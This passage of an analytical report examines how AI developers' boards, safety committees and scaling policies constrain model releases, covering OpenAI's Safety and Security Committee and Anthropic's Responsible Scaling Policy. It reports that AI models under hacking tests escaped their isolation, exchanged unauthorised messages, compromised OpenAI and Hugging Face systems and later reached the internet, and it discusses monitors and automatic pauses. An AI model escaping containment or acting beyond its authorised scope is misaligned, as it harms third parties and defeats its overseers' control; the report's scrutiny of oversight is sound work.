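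The two studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because the second builds on the first and uses its theory. Both predate most of the safety frameworks that large developers have published. A reviewer who can now point to a written capability threshold has an argument that these interviewees lacked, though it helps only if managers accept that the threshold applies.

### What happened to the reviewers

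Many internal teams have not lasted. Several people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 lost their jobs shortly before or after the interview. After one company laid off a full-time ethics employee, a volunteer informally took on some of that person's work.

OpenAI disbanded two of its best-known safety teams in 2024. The Superalignment Team had worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and the AGI Readiness Team had studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Campbell, who was on the AGI Readiness Team, testified that members could look for other jobs in the company but that she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. Closing a team breaks up a group whose members could support each other in an argument with management, though their work may continue if the company moves them closer to its products.

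Objecting alone is riskier. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave started his company's AI ethics programme but left because he expected that he would eventually find a serious fault just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. In the policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) suggested that governments should protect such workers.

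The question became more urgent in autumn 2026, after OpenAI fired several safety researchers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral. A dismissal does not prove that a company was punishing someone for speaking up, but whatever its reason, it can discourage the remaining reviewers from objecting to the next product.

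## OpenAI's board and its power to halt a release

A board of directors can overrule a company's managers, who can usually overrule an internal reviewer. OpenAI's board has unusually strong powers because a nonprofit with a public mission controls the business. In November 2023 the directors used the strongest of these powers and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they reinstated him within five days. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to stop the release of a single model. This power is narrower and may be easier to use.

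### Why the directors gave way in 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Legally, the board's position was very strong. The four needed nobody else's consent, the directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

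But the directors did not control the computing power or staff that OpenAI needed to operate. Microsoft supplied the computing power and offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many also had money at stake, since investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of the company but lost nearly all its staff. On 21 November they agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

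A law firm that reviewed the dispute for OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that worries about product safety had not caused his dismissal. The dispute was not about stopping a particular model, but the loss of trust is hard to separate from safety, because Helen Toner, one of the four directors, believed that Altman had misinformed the board about what the Deployment Safety Board had approved.

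Employees and Microsoft got the dismissal reversed because they could have ruined the company if the board had refused. Few people would resign because a model came out three weeks late, so directors can insist on a delay with much less risk to the company.

### The committee's powers

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board, as reported in PBS's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training*. Altman was a member until that September, when the committee became an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and had kept his board seat through the 2023 upheaval; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. According to OpenAI's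 *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

A year later the committee's powers became part of an agreement between OpenAI and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI revised the plan after pressure from the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both then agreed not to object to the new plan in exchange for a list of commitments.

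The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, contains five that bear on releases:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests (paragraph 8).
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the two (paragraph 9).
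- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get (paragraph 10).
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds (paragraph 11).
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board (paragraph 14).

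Paragraph 11 matters because managers interpret the thresholds. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its extra safeguards did not apply to the model. The committee could have stopped that release without having to show that the safeguards applied.

In the toy model, paragraph 8 requires directors to leave out D, the cost of delay. But directors can still consider that cost as it affects the mission if they sincerely believe that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, or that a delay would benefit a less careful rival.

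On paper, the committee can veto a release. Its veto is harder to weaken than the Deployment Safety Board's was, because OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). But those powers are now only partly voluntary, because OpenAI can no longer withdraw them as it could an ordinary promise.

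The public does not know exactly how far the veto extends. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The company has also not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". A narrow definition could leave much of its work outside the committee's control.

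### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

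This is better evidence of a constraint than anything in the record of Google's or Axon's boards. The committee seems to have delayed the models' release, and delay normally costs sales. But outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed or for how long. Kolter's answer is consistent with either a three-day wait for a missing test or a three-month wait for new safeguards. At the $5 million a week used in the earlier invented example, the first would cost about $2 million and the second about $65 million.

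Both in court and to the Associated Press, Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the agreement allows the committee to require them. Managers may have complied because they knew the committee could force a delay. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers would accept, which would be understandable after 2023. The lack of pushback is consistent with both explanations. A real test of the committee's power would be its refusal of a release that Altman badly wanted, but no such case is public.

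Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. If a model cannot launch before the committee's final review, a member can delay it by asking a question the staff cannot yet answer. The committee loses far less goodwill this way than by objecting formally, and the public sees almost nothing.

Kolter testified before the summer of 2026, so neither formal request can have concerned the events that followed.

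### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known failure of OpenAI's safeguards happened during testing, well before any decision to release the models involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes it in general terms. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

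OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the break-in, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July. The monitors that normally read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

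Employees seem to have made the decisions in June and early July. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Testing appears to fall within its authority, which covers "model development and deployment", but the committee cannot stop tests it doesn't know about. Afterwards OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack.

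A veto over releases could have done little here, because the damage did not depend on a release. The committee would have needed a rule requiring staff to report an escape to it and, preferably, to pause the tests until it replied.

### Slowing down Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra was a more capable model that had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models for this reason. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

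The slowdown came on top of the wider training pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of OpenAI's computing jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

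Customers got a somewhat different product as a result. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned other users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, the older model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a newer model might have improved even without a delay, but restricting access was a commercial sacrifice.

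The capability threshold probably contributed to the extra precautions for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, a stricter rule than the one for its other models. If only the break-in had mattered, OpenAI would have had little reason to treat Astra differently. It is harder to say how long the threshold delayed the launch. Astra came out 27 days after the announcement, but OpenAI had not published a release date beforehand.

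OpenAI also followed its own rule rather loosely. The Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter security. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework should have contained those safeguards before any model came close to the threshold, and that OpenAI was improvising them. The timing also helped OpenAI, which decides when to rate a model Critical and therefore when the strictest rule begins to apply. It said only that Astra might be Critical until it published a post that both formally declared the rating and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

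Neither the August post nor the September one names the people who made these decisions or mentions the committee. The committee presumably reviewed Astra before launch, since it has a right of approval. It may have demanded the delay or agreed to one that managers had already chosen.

### Two frameworks, one of them enforceable

By the time Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI had two safety frameworks: its own Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to satisfy regulators.

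| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Models | Released models and those used by staff | Mainly released models; internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight |
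| Most dangerous models | Stop further development until safeguards are specified | Do not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside experts | Testing by third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations "as available and appropriate" |

The critics who call the newer framework watered down are right about internal models, outside testing and the duty to stop development. But it covers two more kinds of risk than the older document, although OpenAI describes its approach to one of them, manipulation, as exploratory and has set no danger levels for it. OpenAI presents the two documents as complementary, with the older one covering practices that go beyond what the law requires.

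California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but the stricter rules are mostly in the older one. OpenAI left the promise to halt development, among the most expensive a company can make, out of the newer framework, which it wrote for regulators. The newer framework appeared about three months after the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken the older one, and therefore the law. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI needed a document for European regulators anyway, but the new framework makes a similar complaint harder to bring.

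The committee's part in writing the rules also looks smaller than OpenAI once suggested. In 2024 the company said the committee would approve an integrated safety framework. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's lawyers run the process for making changes, and the committee receives the important ones "for oversight". The committee could presumably still object, but the document does not require its approval.

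In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which agree that different senior people now handle different risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

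Whether someone looks at all the risks together matters more than whether this still counts as one team. OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a combination of hacking ability and long-range autonomy, which specialists working separately might miss. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, treats the team's closure as a fact and places it just before the Hugging Face break-in. The closure is disputed, and the Financial Times dated it after the break-in.

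### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

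The appointment satisfied paragraph 14, which required a second nonprofit-only director by late October. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses it as the bare minimum and suggests it was a public-relations move. OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time, which gives that suspicion some support. But the agreement did not require OpenAI to choose someone who thought the AI industry was taking unacceptable risks, or to put that person on the committee that can halt a model's release.

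Nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the board of the corporation they are supposed to oversee. If the committee's four original members are all still serving, three of its five members have both roles. One of them is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot service Poe, according to Not For Private Gain. The overlap has some advantages. Directors of the corporation hear about its plans early and understand its business, and they must put the mission first on safety matters in either role. But it is awkward to ask people to approve a budget that depends on a model's sales and then judge, without considering those sales, whether to release it.

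Even a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board has reason to worry about the share price. The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation. If delaying a release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, almost twice the minimum it planned to spend over the following year. That money is meant for medical research and other good causes, so a director could regard the loss as damage to the mission.

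The committee also has limited time, since all its members are part-time and oversee a company that can train and test several models at once. The agreement requires the corporation to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that anyone worked full-time to help the committee. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit, whose committee can stop the corporation's products, a "grantmaking organization".

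### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again within weeks of restarting its largest run. After a research model reached the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This response was broader than the one in July, when OpenAI patched a crashed server and carried on, and it came before anything comparable to the Hugging Face break-in had happened.

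On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures caught up. OpenAI later said it had needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is the clearest public example of OpenAI withholding a model on safety grounds. The company gave up some sales, but probably only a few weeks' worth. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement, and customers could use the original GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI also acknowledged that, more generally, its stricter demands for evidence slowed releases.

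The cause is much less clear. OpenAI says its own standards were decisive, and that may be true. But Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) pointed to weeks of fierce criticism over models that had escaped and hacked commercial and government websites. California's attorney general was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The training pause might also have interrupted work that the model needed before launch. Even without a framework, OpenAI had good legal and commercial reasons to avoid another accident.

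It is also unclear who made the decision, which EconoTimes attributes only to the company. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, but the timing does not show that the committee ordered the delay, because a delay by managers would have looked the same from outside. If the committee did insist on it, OpenAI is withholding one of the best arguments for its oversight system.

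### The dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups, arguing that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. All three had done work closely related to the summer's events. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

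The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, does not set out OpenAI's reasons in the company's own words, but it responds to several accusations:

- **Leaking to the press.** The researchers deny having given The Information details of model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.
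- **Improper contact with outsiders.** They believe they stayed within their jobs and the rules as they then stood. OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.
- **Reading an executive's email.** Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
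- **Sharing a memo meant for the board.** The researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, so they could not respond.

The letter gives one side of an employment dispute. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who share confidential information, and the letter cannot prove that these three did not share any. Their point about unclear rules is stronger because it holds even if they did. If staff cannot tell which conversations with outside assessors are acceptable, careful employees will have fewer of them.

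That would weaken the committee in particular. Its part-time members cannot inspect training runs themselves, so they rely on what managers and safety staff tell them. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to let assessors inside the company. OpenAI let in its first embedded assessors in November. The committee does not seem to have replied publicly to the letter.

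The letter may also be a sign that the balance of power inside OpenAI has changed since 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with Altman against the board. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If the committee ever blocked a model against Altman's wishes, more of the staff might now support it. But signing a petition is much easier than threatening to resign, and many employees still own shares.

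### The November rules and California's lawsuit

OpenAI turned some of its emergency measures into standing rules on 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company holds safety reviews before staff use and public release. It also now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models continually try to break through the barriers. If a model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

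These rules address the weakness that the break-in exposed, because they apply long before release. An automatic pause is also harder to dismiss than a reviewer's advice. In June, staff noticed suspicious activity and decided they did not have to stop the tests. Under the new system, if the monitors detected the problem, work would stop before people discussed it.

The committee's role in this process is unclear. EconoTimes reports that models have to pass the reviews but does not say who conducts them or whether the committee can reject the result. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the executives appoint. The committee would be more independent in deciding whether to disclose an embarrassing incident.

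OpenAI published the rules in the same week that California sued it. The state says OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents, and it wants a court to order safeguards. OpenAI had announced many of the underlying measures in August, so the lawsuit cannot have caused most of the new rules. The state's investigation, which was public by early September, may have encouraged the company to finish them. If the court grants the order, a judge will be able to enforce safeguards whether or not the committee would have demanded them.

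OpenAI could itself clear up much of the uncertainty about the committee. The 2025 agreement requires the corporation to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September. It asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, how it learned of incidents and what staff it had. The agreement requires none of these details, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a general account of its beneficial work.

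The public has learned more from court cases so far. The committee's two formal delays became known because Musk sued OpenAI and a lawyer could question Kolter under oath. California's lawyers may be able to ask what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in, and whether it had any part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

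## Anthropic's scaling policy and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's safety committee is now partly based on an agreement with two attorneys general, while Anthropic relies more on arrangements it designed itself. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, applies directly to decisions about models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, has influence mainly through its power to elect most of the company's directors.

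### How the policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, though for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research.

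The company can reach the fourth threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI to improve at twice the rate it would have without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of that increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

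Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds, because yearly gains multiply. Suppose a company normally triples its computing power each year and also gets three times as much out of each unit. Its effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. At double the rate, it would achieve that 81-fold growth in a single year.

Anthropic has no fixed test score for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

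The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one situation, when Anthropic admits that the risk from the industry's AI is high but relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. This rule gives the trustees something close to a veto in what may be the most dangerous cases. But the policy does not give them the job of deciding when the rule applies, so in practice the two executives who would need their approval probably decide.

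Other people can object but can't stop anything. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to someone other than the officer who runs it. The Trust can ask for an outside review, and reviewers may publish their criticisms.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists can differ greatly. At the higher weapons threshold, the industry list calls for protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, while Anthropic itself promises to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses.

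### The first real test: Claude Opus 4

The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, was simpler and stricter. It defined capability levels and matched each with safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

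A year later the company reviewed its own compliance and admitted in its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin it had promised. It judged, plausibly, that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

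The policy first affected a major product in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers (separate AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security against theft of the model.

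This is the best evidence that the policy has changed a product. Anthropic set the rule long before it had Opus 4 to sell, and described its plans for these classifiers in October 2024. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions about biology. But the safeguards do not seem to have delayed the launch, and OpenAI applied similar ones to its ChatGPT agent two months later. Anthropic might well have adopted them without the policy, though perhaps not so soon.

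Anthropic also narrowed one of its promises eight days before the launch. The ASL-3 rules had required it to protect its models against theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. On 14 May it exempted all sophisticated insiders. Stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is hard, and Anthropic called the revision minor, but the company made it just before it had to meet the original requirement.

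### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its general promise to pause:

| Version | Rule on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause the training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Still pause or restrict models if safeguards are not ready |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | No general duty to pause; promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing |
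| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | The same, with a clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Even the early versions had escape clauses. The 2023 text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 text let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent protection.

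Version 3.0 made that exception the main principle. The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment, but only if it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the threshold for AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A further commitment applies when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the industry recommendations. The sentence added in version 3.1 gives Anthropic no new obligation, since any company is free to pause.

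Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The argument has some merit, because one company's pause removes only that company's share of the risk. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only if it holds when rivals continue. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

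Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Others may have misunderstood what Anthropic was promising. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, acknowledges that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

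A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. The critic said they had contrasted this explicit commitment with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, staff used the strict reading to win trust, and it is hard to blame outsiders for believing it.

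### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, about six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic still held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had anything similar. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei later cited the decision to hold Mythos back for four months as an example of Anthropic putting safety first.

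The policy almost certainly did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. None of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks, and Anthropic's log of the 2026 revisions shows no such threshold being removed. In the model's system card, the company attributed the restriction mainly to the model's hacking abilities rather than to the policy. Management chose to restrict the model and could have released it more widely without breaking any threshold rule.

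Anthropic probably gave up a good deal of money by keeping an exceptional model from most customers for months, though the public doesn't know how much. A limited release may also have suited a company short of computing power, and news of a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. These motives could have made the decision easier, but they don't rule out a real sacrifice.

OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks when it dealt with Astra, and Anthropic's policy did not, yet both companies restricted models that were very good at hacking. This suggests that they acted largely because of the danger itself and the prospect of lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI's written threshold may still have affected what the company told the public, because it gave outsiders a standard for judging the decision.

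### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred. In an amended prospectus, it also warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the third version, Anthropic reported that it had met it, and left out an earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. A day before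 that filing, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model was below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both judgements can be right, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Acting on expectations makes sense for this threshold, because a company that waits for faster progress to show up in test results will act only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's forecast. The company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A few days earlier, it had also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

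Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Investors can sue a company that leaves important information out of a share prospectus, so securities law may have done more than the scaling policy to make the decision public so quickly.

### What the November decision required

At this threshold, Anthropic's own list contains five plans:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting models from theft
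- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or models
- systematically assess its models' alignment, including by studying their inner workings
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws
- publish its progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review

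None of these requires a pause, and the policy sets no deadlines for them. Anthropic had already started on some of them well before November. It had launched the security research by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Setting the threshold in advance may have encouraged Anthropic to do this work early, as such a rule should.

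It is less clear whether the decision requires an outside review of the next Risk Report. The detailed rules require one when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the company has removed information important to judging the risk. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but has not named a model that crosses it, so it could argue that the rule does not yet apply, although refusing a review after that declaration would look bad.

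The remaining duty to delay almost certainly doesn't apply either. Anthropic may be about to build a model that crosses the threshold, but the duty applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Amodei has written that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The 2025 version of the policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it required security that could at least protect Anthropic's models from theft by states. The 2026 version moves security of roughly that standard to the industry list, so Anthropic can now cross the threshold without it, provided that it works on the problem.

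The July version was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. In its S-1, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

### The delays that Anthropic chose

Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced several measures that went beyond the policy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to better protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research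 to make later models more capable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as a first move towards the legislation he wants. The November decision may have contributed to the six-week delay, because the reasons for the delay, security and alignment, match the plans attached to the threshold. But Anthropic was also under political pressure as calls for new restrictions grew in Washington. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

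If the delay lasts, it will be one of the costlier precautions any developer has taken, but investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. The shares may have risen for other reasons, or investors may have expected the delay to cost little.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that, according to the same report, Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughably inadequate and considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to dangerously powerful AI. The six waits would then add only 84 days in total. Amodei does call the measure an experiment and a "first small step", and a longer wait would presumably hurt Anthropic more if its rivals did not join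 in.

The six-week delay closely resembles what the original policy promised, a pause in training while safeguards catch up. Anthropic had deleted that promise nine months earlier, so the company evidently does not need a rule to pause. Without one, however, Amodei and his colleagues decide when a pause begins and what is enough to end it, and they could shorten it without breaking a promise.

### Who the trustees are and whom they elect

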